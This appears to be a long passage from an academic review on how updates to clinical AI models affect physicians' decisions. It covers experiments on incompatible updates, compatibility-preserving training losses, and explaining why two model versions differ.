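Her wrong decisions could have three causes. The new version makes errors that the old one did not, she may not know about the update, and she does not know why the outputs changed. The last of these is update opacity in Hatherley's original sense. The three can occur separately, though people often treat them as one problem. An update that introduced no new errors would not mislead her even if nobody could explain it, and a warning about elderly patients would help her even if it gave no reason for the errors. The registrar in Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example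 is in much the same position, since what clinicians had learned about when to rely on the system no longer held after the update. Neither example shows that a lack of explanation does harm by itself.

### The 2019 experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object "defective" or "not defective". They could accept the label or have the correct answer computed. The game assigned the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for example every object that was both blue and square.

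Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers who computed the answer themselves earned nothing, which represented the time lost by doing the work. With these payoffs, a worker should accept a label only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average.

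The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The researchers divided the workers into three groups:

- For one group, Marvin became more accurate but the description of its errors stayed the same, for example blue squares.
- Another group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might now err only on small blue squares.
- The remaining group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin erred on some objects it had previously got right.

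Compatible updates improved team performance. After the incompatible update, workers did worse than those whose Marvin was never updated and was still only 80% accurate. The updated group's performance dropped, then stabilised again as they learned the new pattern.

The claim that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions comes from this result. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a post by members of the research team, uses the result to argue that developers should optimise the combined performance of the person and the system.

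The pay-offs made the result more likely. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin erred could earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the improvement was worth only 15 cents to such a worker, who would lose more than that by wrongly accepting one extra label while learning the new pattern of errors. With a smaller penalty or a longer game, the same update might have increased the worker's earnings. A worker who accepted every label would have gained about 75 cents from the update, whatever the pattern of errors.

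A heavy penalty for mistakes is reasonable in a study meant to resemble medicine, and the experiment is good evidence that new errors can harm team performance. But the groups knew the same things about the update and differed in where Marvin erred, so the experiment can't show whether the harm would have been smaller if workers had known about the update or understood the reasons for the new errors.

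### Whether people notice an unannounced change

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell when a system is using a different model. They asked 252 people to identify the subjects of American Civil War portraits. For each portrait, a face-recognition model searched a photo database and listed possible matches. Each person did eight searches, each with either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model, chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

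They were right 48.87% of the time, slightly less often than expected from guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases in which the model had changed and in 62% of those in which it hadn't, even though the older model listed 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20.

The researchers had asked the participants to look for a change. A busy physician with no reason to suspect one would presumably be less likely to notice it. But the participants never used one model for long, and a radiologist who had worked with the same version for two years might well do better. Because the versions were switched at random, participants also couldn't learn what to expect from one before using the other, so the experiment provides evidence about whether people notice changes but little evidence about how disruptive those changes are.

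Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model hardly improved people's performance. Participants identified 56% of the true matches on the list with the older model and 63% with the newer one, and they accepted false matches about equally often with both. But these percentages leave out true matches that the model failed to list. In the researchers' own tests, the older model found 54% of the true matches and the newer one 76%. Multiplying the figures suggests that people found roughly 30% of all true matches with the older model and 48% with the newer one, so they seem to have benefited considerably from the improvement even though they could not detect it.

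Users can therefore benefit from an improvement they don't notice, as the colleague who accepted every readmission prediction did. Missing an update is more dangerous for users who had good reason to trust the old version on certain cases and keep trusting the model on those cases after the update has made it unreliable on them.

### What people make of an update they know about

Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical photographs, to keep diaries for two weeks. The users knew a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody had told them how the two differed. Each investigated ten photographs. They preferred the new model for 54 of the 100 photographs, the old one for 27, and a combination of both for 19.

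The users also came up with explanations, many of them conflicting. Two suspected that the old model gave extra weight to soldiers' headgear. One thought that the new model could read words on the photographs. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time to return results. This is the closest any of these studies comes to update opacity, because the users knew that the model had changed but not why its results were different. However, the study did not measure whether wrong guesses led to wrong identifications, and it had no comparison group that received a correct explanation. It does show that people form their own theories when they don't know the reason for a change. A physician might similarly decide, after two odd results, that a new version works poorly for patients with pacemakers.

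Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied changes in an AI's explanations. Participants had to decide which of 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each one, an AI gave a recommendation and the two features that had contributed most to it, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. The new version gave the same recommendations as the old one would have, but its explanations differed between groups. In one group, the new explanations named the same features as the old version's. In another, they usually shared one feature with the old explanations, and in a third, they shared almost none.

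The 361 people in the analysis noticed the changes, but the changes had no reliable effect on how often they followed the recommendations. The same was true in a second experiment, on predicting which borrowers would default on a loan. There, participants' stated trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations matched their own ideas about what mattered better or worse than the old ones had. Physicians' approval of a clinical system could thus rise or fall when its explanations change, even if its outputs stay exactly the same.

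Explanations of updates may still make a difference to decisions. In this study, no recommendation had changed, so there was no changed output to explain. Participants also never learned whether the recommendations were right, so they had little reason to follow them more or less often. Most had no accurate mental model for the update to disturb. After the first 15 mushrooms, only 98 of the 361 participants correctly answered all three questions about patterns that had appeared repeatedly.

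### The belief that newer means better

Among those 98 people, the ones who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the new version was more accurate. They had no feedback to support this, so some people seem to treat change itself as a sign of progress.

Announcing an update can also raise trust. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, showed 300 people pictures of either shapes or animals. Half of the pictures were familiar, such as a cat, and half unfamiliar, such as a markhor. A simulated AI named 80% of the first ten pictures correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants read that the AI's model had been updated. Others saw an apology, a promise to do better, a denial of responsibility or no message.

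On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals when the AI began to fail. Without a message, trust recovered only partly. With the update message, it rose above its original level and was about 0.7 points higher than without a message. The AI was exactly as accurate as at the start, and equally accurate in all groups, so nothing justified the extra trust.

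The message was not neutral, though, because it began with an acknowledgment that people had lost trust in the AI and ended with the hope that they could trust it again. Participants had also just watched the AI fail badly, so an update looked like a repair. Physicians might react less strongly to a routine update of a system that had been working well.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examined whether people can recognise a harmful update. In the experiment, 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent in a simple game about collecting coloured balls. After each of five rounds, the researchers used the corrections to select a new version of the agent. A control group received every update automatically. The other participants watched both versions play and chose which to keep. The researchers warned them that the new version could be worse.

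Some participants watched the two versions on the board they had just corrected, and others watched them on a board chosen to make the difference in scores as large as possible. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board they had corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the other board.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to a tendency to assume that updates help. That may be part of the reason, especially since the participants had supplied the corrections themselves and so had reason to expect an improvement. But a new version can be better on the corrected board and worse on most others, so some participants may have judged what they saw correctly and still made the wrong choice. A physician who tries a new version on a few patients could make the same mistake without any bias towards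 updates.

Expecting an improvement is also not unreasonable, since 65% of the updates in the control group raised the agent's average score. The expectation becomes harmful when it discourages people from checking whether the new version is better for the case in front of them.

The belief that newer means better differs from automation bias. A physician with a strong automation bias accepts every version's outputs without checking them, and so benefits when the overall number of errors falls. A physician who holds this belief may check the old version's outputs carefully but stop checking after the update. In the readmission example, that would remove the protection that checking gave to any group in which the new version still makes errors.

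The evidence that this happens is limited. Pareek and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the increase in trust after the update message. Wang and Yin did find a link with behaviour. Among the 98 people who had learned the mushroom patterns, those who thought accuracy had improved more also tended to show a larger rise in agreement with the recommendations. But the link could run the other way, since people who happened to agree with the new version more often may have concluded that it was more accurate. Neither study measured whether people stopped checking.

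### Whether opacity makes recovery slower

Hatherley expects update opacity to worsen the drops in performance that can follow an update. One way it could do this is by making users take longer to recover. The studies so far varied other things:

| Study | Did new errors vary? | Did knowledge of the update vary? | Did explanations of changed outputs vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
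| Wang and Yin | No, recommendations stayed the same | No, everyone knew | No, there were no changed outputs |
| Mohanty and colleagues, experiment | Yes, between two models | No, nobody was told | No |
| Mohanty and colleagues, diaries | Yes, between the same two models | No, everyone knew | No |
| Pareek and colleagues | No | Yes, along with the tone of the message | No |
| Solomon and colleagues | Yes, some updates helped and some harmed | No, everyone knew | No, but demonstrations of the change varied |

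None of these studies compared people who had an explanation of the changed outputs with people who had none, so none directly supports Hatherley's claim. The closest is the study by Solomon and colleagues, whose contrasting boards helped people recognise harmful updates by showing what had changed, but didn't explain why. The study also measured which version people chose, not how quickly they adapted to it.

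The learning rule makes part of the claim plausible. In the readmission example, the new version is right for 180 of 200 elderly patients, or 90%. Suppose the doctor saw the old version get all 200 elderly patients right, and then sees the new version get 45 of 50 more right. If she doesn't know about the update, she will combine the cases and conclude that the system is right (200 + 45)/250 = 98% of the time. If she knows about it and counts her earlier experience as only 10 patients, she will arrive at (10 + 45)/60, or about 92%, which is much closer to the true 90%.

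Knowing that an update has happened can therefore speed up recovery if it leads people to rely less on their old experience. But it may also lead them to trust the system more, as in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues. Announcing an update without details could help or hurt, depending on which effect is stronger.

If the doctor learned that the new version errs on about one in ten elderly patients, she could immediately start checking its outputs for those patients, even without an explanation of why the outputs changed. An explanation would also help if it let her predict errors that nobody had listed. For example, if she knew that the retraining data included few nursing home patients, she might be careful with those patients before anyone had counted the errors.

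Researchers could test Hatherley's claim by giving all participants the same incompatible update and varying only what they are told about it. One group would be told only that an update had happened, a second would also be told where the new errors were, and a third would also be told why those errors occurred. If the third group recovered faster than the second, that would be evidence that opacity itself slows recovery.

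### From online games to clinics

None of these studies tested physicians making medical decisions, so how far their results apply to medicine is a matter of judgement. No published experiment or field study appears to have followed physicians' decisions through a model update. Even comparisons based on real patients, such as Wong and colleagues' study of two versions of the Epic sepsis model, have focused on the accuracy of the scores.

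The biggest difference is feedback. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study knew within seconds whether they had been wrong to trust Marvin. A doctor who predicts a readmission within 30 days may have to wait a month to find out, and never will if the patient goes to another hospital. If the system flags a patient who then stays well on the support programme, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

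Suppose the doctor discharges five elderly patients a week and the new version is wrong about one in ten. If she learned every outcome, she would see an error about every two weeks. If she learned only one outcome in five, she would see one about every ten weeks. A vendor that updates the system every three months would then replace it after she had seen only one or two errors, too few to reveal a pattern. She might therefore never catch up, whereas a worker in the game had time to recover before it ended.

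Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining physicians after each update is practical if updates are frequent. An update can also change many outputs at once, and they point out that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a form people can understand.

Missing feedback can also distort what physicians learn. Participants in the study by Pareek and colleagues were more willing to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture if it had just named a familiar one correctly. Physicians might likewise use the cases they can judge to decide whether to trust the AI on those they can't. This works only if an update affects both kinds of case alike. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison of two Transpara versions, the newer one gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not to more of those diagnosed between screening rounds. A radiologist who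 judged the update by the cancers found at screening, which are known sooner, would overestimate how much it had improved detection of the others.

Physicians can also judge some cases themselves, whereas the workers in the game could not judge the objects at all. A cardiologist who sees a normal heart scan labelled as abnormal may reject the output without knowing about the update. This should make new errors less harmful where physicians can recognise them, though it offers little protection in the cases where they most need the system.

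The game probably also exaggerates the harm from misplaced trust because a worker who did not trust Marvin could always get the correct answer. A doctor who does not trust a system has to rely on other tests or her own judgement, which may be wrong about the same patient. When she accepts a wrong output after an update, she would sometimes have made the wrong decision without the system too.

Longer studies of people at work could help, but they are rare. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, includes a delivery-planning experiment in which the AI's performance changed over four sessions in two weeks. It also includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used a planning tool for several years. Across the thesis's studies, early experiences sometimes anchored people's behaviour, so that they temporarily relied on a system too much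 or too little. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system. If physicians are similar, those who have used a system for years may excuse a new version's first errors as isolated lapses.

Many physicians may also have no detailed mental model of where their AI system errs. Bansal and colleagues' result depends on workers having learned where Marvin erred, which they did through immediate feedback on dozens of simple objects. Physicians who learn outcomes late or not at all may know only roughly how good a system is. An incompatible update would then do less harm than it did in the game, because these physicians had not been using the old version selectively. It would do the most harm where physicians had learned a system's weaknesses well, perhaps because they see many similar patients and learn their outcomes, and the vendor then changed those weaknesses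 without telling them.

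## Training an update to keep what the old version got right

New errors are most dangerous when physicians have learned where the old version was reliable. Developers can try to prevent such errors during training, so that physicians have less to relearn. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed a way to do this, and other researchers have since adapted it to risk rankings, images and language models.

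### Why ordinary training breaks old successes

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a quantity called the loss. Risk models usually use the log loss. For one patient, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a patient develops sepsis, a model that gave a risk of 60% has a loss of 0.51, and a model that gave 10% has a loss of 2.30.

This formula does not refer to the previous version. In the earlier example, updates A and B both made 15 errors in 100 patients, so counting errors does not distinguish them, even though A broke one case and B broke 10. But many settings of a model's parameters often fit the data about equally well, so developers may be able to find one that breaks fewer cases and is hardly less accurate.

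### Penalising new errors

Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × dissonance

Dissonance is the ordinary loss counted only on cases the old version got right. Suppose dissonance has a weight of 2 and the new version gives a risk of 10% to a patient who develops sepsis, which makes the ordinary loss 2.30. If the old version also missed this patient, the dissonance is zero and the total loss stays at 2.30. If the old version correctly raised an alert, the total loss is 2.30 + 2 × 2.30 = 6.9, three times as large.

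In effect, every patient the old version got right counts three times in training, and every patient it got wrong counts once. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) contrast this with boosting, a standard technique that gives extra weight to the cases an earlier model got wrong. Dissonance gives those cases relatively less weight, even though they are the ones an update could correct.

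Bansal and colleagues tried a range of weights when predicting deaths in hospital, reoffending and loan defaults. Up to a point, compatibility rose with little loss of performance. Beyond that, each further gain in compatibility brought a larger loss of performance.

### Imitating the old version

A simpler idea is to train the new version to reproduce the old version's risk estimates, but this also copies the old version's mistakes. Engineers call this method distillation and often use it to make a small model behave like a large one.

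A patient may develop sepsis even though the old version put the risk at 5%. For this patient alone, the ordinary loss is lowest at a predicted risk of 100%, and the imitation term is lowest at 5%. With equal weights, their sum is lowest at 52.5%. Dissonance leaves this patient out because the old version was wrong, so it does not pull the predicted risk towards 5%.

Bansal and colleagues also tried imitating the old version only where it was right, but this still copies poor risk estimates. For example, the old version might correctly trigger an alert for a patient with sepsis by giving a risk of 25%, above a threshold of 20%. Imitation then pulls the new risk towards 25%, while dissonance pushes it towards 100%. With logistic regression, dissonance gave a better trade-off than either form of imitation on all three tasks. The researchers attribute this to the old models being less accurate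 and less well calibrated, so that their risk estimates were not worth copying. Imitation might do better when the old version is already good.

### Preserving the old version's ranking

Ötles and colleagues designed a similar loss for models that rank patients by risk. It is

α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (1 − smoothed rank-based compatibility),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The smoothing is necessary because training proceeds in small steps, and rank-based compatibility changes only at the moment two patients swap places. The researchers therefore replace the question of whether a pair is in the right order with the curve 1/(1 + e^(−s × d)). Here d is the risk of the patient who had the outcome minus the risk of the one who did not, and s sets the steepness. If s is 10, a pair counts as 0.88 when the right patient is 20 percentage points ahead, 0.5 when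 the two are level, and 0.12 when the right patient is 20 points behind.

They tested the loss in the intensive-care experiment described earlier, on 8,577 patients and with 40 repetitions. With α at 0.5 and equal weight on AUROC and compatibility in choosing the final model, rank-based compatibility rose by 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035) and AUROC changed by −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011). The setup favoured ordinary training, because the researchers could pick the best of 150 ordinary updates but of only three trained with the new loss.

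They also tried 11 values of α, each with 11 degrees of emphasis on AUROC in the final choice. In 57 of these 121 settings, compatibility improved significantly and AUROC did not drop significantly. A drop can be real without being statistically significant, so these results do not establish that AUROC was preserved. In the one repetition that the paper describes in detail, the old version had an AUROC of 0.805 and the best ordinary update had 0.855. A drop of 0.030, which the interval does not rule out, would erase more than half of a gain of that size. To show that the new loss function preserves AUROC, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable drop beforehand and then show that the actual drop is smaller.

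### What a gain of 0.019 might mean on a ward

Ötles and colleagues did not test their models with clinicians, so the effect at the bedside is unknown. In a hypothetical ward of 20 patients, two of whom will die, there are 36 pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives. If the old version's AUROC is 0.80, it ranks about 29 of these pairs correctly. At the experiment's average rates, an ordinary update would misrank about 1.5 of those 29 pairs, and an update trained for compatibility would misrank about 1.0. No physician would notice a difference of half a pair per ward.

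The compatible update would also correct fewer old mistakes, fixing about 2.0 pairs that the old version had misranked, compared with about 2.9 for the ordinary update. An update's gain in accuracy is the number of pairs it fixes minus the number it breaks, so if two updates are equally accurate, the one that breaks fewer pairs must also fix fewer, by the same number. Here the compatible update was slightly less accurate on average, so the number of corrections it lost was larger than the number of new errors it avoided.

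So compatibility helps patients as a group only if physicians make better decisions with the more compatible version. That is plausible if they have learned in detail where the old version is reliable, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game had. If they have only a rough idea of how good the system is, choosing the more compatible version gives up some corrections for little benefit.

In this example, compatibility training gives physicians little more reason to trust the changes that remain. About 67% of the changed pairs would be improvements after the compatible update, compared with about 65% after the ordinary one. Compatibility training makes changed outputs much more trustworthy only if it removes errors without also losing many corrections.

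### An update that adds laboratory results

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test. The models predicted hospital admission for 78,475 emergency visits, three hours after arrival. The old model used information such as age and vital signs, and the update added laboratory results, which 83% of the patients had by then.

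Adding the laboratory results raised the AUROC to 0.802, compared with 0.767 for a model retrained on the old inputs. But among patients who had no laboratory results, the update misranked 5.7% of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly. Training with Ötles and colleagues' loss reduced this to 1.2%, but it also lowered the AUROC to 0.785, losing about half of the improvement from the laboratory results.

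The loss was also only partly effective at keeping untested patients on an alert list. The researchers imagined that staff would review the 20% of visits with the highest risk:

| Model | Admitted patients without laboratory results who were on the list |
|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 18.8% |
| Ordinary update with laboratory results | 4.2% |
| Update trained for rank-based compatibility | 13.5% |
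| Ordinary update with separate thresholds for tested and untested patients | 18.7% |

Separate thresholds worked better than compatibility training because most of the damage came from tested patients moving above untested patients in the ranking, not from changes in the order of the untested patients. Siddappa and colleagues also tried freezing the old model and adding a separate term for the laboratory results. This kept the untested patients in exactly their old order, but the list still caught only 7.3% of the untested patients who needed admission. Separate thresholds only slightly reduced the share of all admitted patients that the list caught, from 38.4% to 38.1%. They also worked at a second hospital.

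Moving untested patients down, as the ordinary update did, may not have been a mistake. Doctors tend to order tests for sicker patients, and the update's risks for untested patients were closer to their actual admission rate. The list gained about three tested patients who needed admission for every untested patient it lost. Still, a seriously ill patient could drop off the list just because nobody had ordered a blood test yet. A hospital has to decide whether to accept that risk, and it can't do so from a compatibility score alone.

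### Methods for images

Developers of medical imaging systems often want to add new data without losing what the system has already learned, and sometimes they can't access the old patients' images. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes systems that keep several sets of parameters and choose the most suitable one for each scan. *CARL-CXR* (2026) leaves the main network for reading chest X-rays unchanged and adds a small module for each new dataset. *PICE* (2026) adds capacity to a classifier only when the existing network is insufficient, and stores statistical summaries instead of patients' images. Its developers tested it on images of skin, the digestive tract and tissue samples.

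These methods aim to maintain average performance on earlier data, which does not guarantee that individual results stay the same. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* and try to directly reduce the number of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

They trained an old network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and a new one on all of them. A medical equivalent would be adding new diagnoses to a system that classifies skin lesions. During training, their method gives the new categories a bonus, so the network has to learn the old categories more firmly to overcome it. The bonus is removed when the network is in use, which leaves the old categories with an advantage. The new network also learns from the old network and from a new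 one trained in the ordinary way, with extra weight on the images each gets right.

They compared this with an earlier method in which the new network imitates the averaged outputs of eight new networks and the old one. Averaging cancels out much of the randomness of training. The errors on new categories in this table follow from the published totals:

| Network and training method | Broken cases, old categories | Errors, old categories | Errors, new categories |
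|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, ordinary | 9.2% | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Same size, imitating the average | 7.6% | 27.3% | 37.0% |
| Same size, bonus method | 6.1% | 24.7% | 40.8% |
| Larger, ordinary | 6.1% | 22.3% | 30.4% |
| Larger, imitating the average | 4.3% | 20.4% | 28.3% |
| Larger, bonus method | 3.8% | 19.2% | 30.7% |

The bonus method broke the fewest cases, and its overall error rate was slightly lower than that of ordinary training. But when the network stayed the same size, the bonus method made more errors on the new categories, 40.8% instead of 37.4%. In medicine, those could be the diagnoses the vendor wanted to add. Imitating the average broke more cases but improved results on both old and new categories.

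This seems the better place for a vendor to start. Changes caused by a new random starting point carry no new medical information, so removing them need not keep the model from learning from the new data. The main drawback is the extra computing time, since the vendor has to train several networks for each update.

### Methods for language models

Developers who have access to a language model's weights have several options. Schumann and colleagues (2024), cited in *RAGFlip* (2026), mix the weights of the old and new models to reduce broken cases while preserving gains. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates transplanting parts of a model to restore abilities lost in an update, without retraining. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on that makes the new model more compatible with the old one. The add-on reduced broken cases from 10.3% to 6.1% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but they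 rose from 3.1% to 3.3% in an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. It helped most when the two versions were about equally good. All four models are now far out of date.

A vendor whose clinical tool runs on another company's model may not have access to the weights. If the company still offers the old model, the vendor could run both versions and choose between their answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions methods that choose or combine the two versions' answers for each case. But to choose well, the vendor has to know which new answers are likely to be wrong.

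In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain in only one of three examples, because it also discarded correct new answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was a good predictor of broken cases among questions the old model had answered correctly (AUROC 0.82 to 0.85), but across all questions the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63. A hospital would have to screen all questions, since it doesn't know in advance when the old model is right. The signals in the study also required access to the models' internal workings.

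Going back to the old model for every request can be worse than updating. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements about search results, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

### When medical practice has changed

Compatibility training is riskiest when the vendor updates the model because its answers have become outdated. Ötles and colleagues split their patients at random, so their old and new data came from the same mix of years and practices. Their experiment therefore cannot show what happens after a change in practice.

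Suppose, for example, that the old sepsis model gives a certain kind of patient a risk of 10%, below the alert threshold of 20%. Then a new infection spreads, and 30 of 100 recent patients of this kind develop sepsis. If the model is flexible enough to fit this group separately, ordinary retraining raises their predicted risk to 30%, and the system starts issuing alerts for them.

With dissonance added at a weight of 1, the 70 patients who stayed well count twice, because the old version never raised an alert for this group and so was right about them. The new risk is 30/(30 + 140), or 17.6%, which is still too low for an alert. Any weight above about 0.7 also prevents the alert. Dissonance can also preserve unnecessary alerts. If the old version raised alerts for another group whose sepsis rate has since fallen to 15%, a weight of 1 gives them a risk of 26%, and the alerts continue.

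Old records can make this worse. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* points out that definitions of heart failure have changed, so labels from a decade ago may no longer be correct. If a vendor retrains on a mix of old and new records, the old version will seem right about many patients whose labels are obsolete, and dissonance will give those patients extra weight.

Another problem is that when an alert leads doctors to prevent sepsis, it looks like a false alarm in the records, so dissonance does nothing to preserve the alert.

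Vendors can reduce these risks by correcting old labels and leaving out patients for whom practice has changed. They can also use recent data to decide how much of the old version to keep. *Upgrading survival models with CARE* (2025) combines the old and new models' predictions and chooses the mix by testing it on data held back from training. If the old model no longer predicts well, it should receive little weight. Developers can use this method without the original patient data if they can still get the old model's predictions. But the method chooses the mix that predicts best, which may not be the one that keeps the most of the old model's correct predictions.

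### Preserving what one physician has learned

The usual compatibility losses give equal weight to every case the old version got right, but a physician relies on only some of them. Martinez and colleagues imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's overall accuracy on moles from 70% to 90%, but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%.

They personalise the loss by giving extra weight to cases from a user's own history. They measured how much accuracy an update kept at different levels of compatibility, and personalisation improved this trade-off by around 20% on average for individual users. One user's improvement was over 300%, but six of the 20 users whose results they list did worse than with the standard method. The users were students whose answers the system was predicting, not people acting on its advice. The method also assumes that a user's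 future cases will resemble past ones, which would not hold for a doctor who changes departments.

Personalised versions could give two colleagues in a hospital different answers about the same patient. The vendor would also have to validate every personal version, and few physicians see enough patients for that. A version for each clinic might be more practical, especially if the clinics rarely share patients. Martinez and colleagues tried personalising for groups instead of individuals, using data on income and reoffending, but the average improvements were smaller, about 13% and 5%.

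### Fewer changes, but no explanations

Compatibility training reduces the number of changed outputs but doesn't explain any of them, and it may make outputs harder to explain. In the sepsis example, the risk of 17.6% matches neither the old model's estimate nor the rate among recent patients. To understand where that figure came from, a physician would need to know about the extra term in the loss.

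Rarer errors are also harder for physicians to notice. A physician who sees 20 outputs a week and learns every outcome would see two broken cases a week with update B, but only one every five weeks with update A. A single error in five weeks looks like bad luck, so the physician may keep trusting the system in the cases where it has become unreliable.

This is not a good reason to prefer more errors, because even if physicians missed update A's only new error, they would have to catch all 10 of update B's for fewer to get through. But it does mean that a hospital should not wait for its physicians to report problems after a highly compatible update. Such an update is also easier to check by hand. If the hospital compared each update with the old version on 1,000 recent patients, update B would change 250 outputs and update A only 70, which is few enough for a clinician to read all 70 records.

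## Explaining why two versions differ

Clinicians who read the records of all 70 patients whose outputs changed may learn which version was right about each patient. They still won't know why the versions disagreed, because most tools for explaining AI outputs deal with one model at a time.

### Explanations of a single version

The usual tools produce post-hoc explanations. A saliency map is a heat map laid over a scan, marking the areas that most influenced the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) highlights the words or image regions that mattered most, and works with any kind of model. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each input a number showing how far it moved a patient's prediction from the average prediction.

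All of these tools describe the version that is running. A hospital that has kept the old version can run the same tool on both and compare the results, but the comparison may be hard to interpret. SHAP measures how each input moves a prediction away from the model's average prediction, and the update may have changed that average too. Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the output, but not how they influenced it.

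Explanations can also go out of date. Hatherley quotes a standard example, in which a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get a loan. If the lender retrains its model while the applicant is looking for a better-paid job, £45,000 may no longer be enough. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, researchers working on explanation and time have mostly studied this problem and have done less work on explaining how one version of a model differs from the next.

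### Counterfactual and bi-factual questions

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Tim Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021) gives the example of a program that labels a picture of a bird as a crow. If someone asks why, the bird's beak, feathers and wings are part of the answer. If they ask why the label is "crow" instead of "magpie", those features are useless because magpies have them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring.

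The question about the magpie is counterfactual, because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. A bi-factual question asks why one thing happened in one case and a different thing happened in another. For example, "Why did the system diagnose pneumonia instead of heart failure?" is counterfactual. The question becomes bi-factual if last month's version diagnosed heart failure from the same findings and we ask why today's diagnosis is different. Miller explicitly includes the case in which a developer has updated the model and the input may be the same.

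On Miller's account, an explanation of why two results differ has to cite a difference between the two cases that helped cause those results. That difference is in the data when one model is run on two patients, but when two versions are run on the same data it can only be in the model, so the explanation has to name the parts of the model that changed. This works well for a short formula, but retraining a neural network from scratch changes practically every weight, and a list of millions of new weights would seem to satisfy the definition without helping anyone.

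Bi-factual questions can also be about outputs that stayed the same. Suppose the old version used the higher of two blood markers of inflammation, and the new version uses only the first. A patient whose first marker is higher gets the same result from both versions. But a patient with only the second marker raised may no longer get an alert. A hospital that looked only at changed outputs in a small sample could miss this difference.

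Some clinicians seem to want this kind of comparison, though between patients rather than versions of a system. Miller cites a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care in which some clinicians asked to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021, Miller knew of no method that answered bi-factual questions. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) refined Miller's definitions, but only for counterfactual explanations, and in 2025 Hatherley was still calling for research on the bi-factual kind.

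### A score with two inputs

This invented risk score is simple enough that we can explain exactly why two versions differ. A hospital uses logistic regression to predict which patients with an infection will need intensive care. The inputs are the patient's age in years and blood lactate in millimoles per litre. Lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. The system raises an alert when the predicted risk is 40% or more.

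Old sum = −5 + 0.03 × age + 0.6 × lactate

New sum = −5.2 + 0.05 × age + 0.3 × lactate

For a patient aged 80 with a lactate of 3, the old model's sum is −0.8 and the new model's is −0.3. The predicted risk rises from 31% to 43%, which triggers an alert.

A counterfactual explanation of the new output would be that there would have been no alert if the patient's lactate had been below 2.6. This is true and shows how close the patient is to the threshold. But it can't explain the change, since both versions received a lactate of 3. The bi-factual answer comes from subtracting one formula from the other:

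| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −5.0 | −5.2 | −0.2 |
| Age of 80 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.6 |
| Lactate of 3 | +1.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| **Sum** | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The alert appeared because age now counts for more, and this outweighed the lower weight for lactate and the lower constant.

Even here, the size of each share depends on the reference point. The table measures age from zero, as if comparing the patient with a newborn. SHAP would compare the patient with an average one. If the average patient is 60 and has a lactate of 2, the average patient's sum rose by 0.4, from −2.0 to −1.6. Being 20 years older than average now adds 0.4 more than it did, and having a lactate one unit above average adds 0.3 less. These shares also total +0.5. Both splits are correct, but in the table, age accounts for more than three times the whole change, while in the SHAP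 version, much of the change is a general rise in risk unrelated to this patient's age. An explanation tool should therefore show which reference point it uses.

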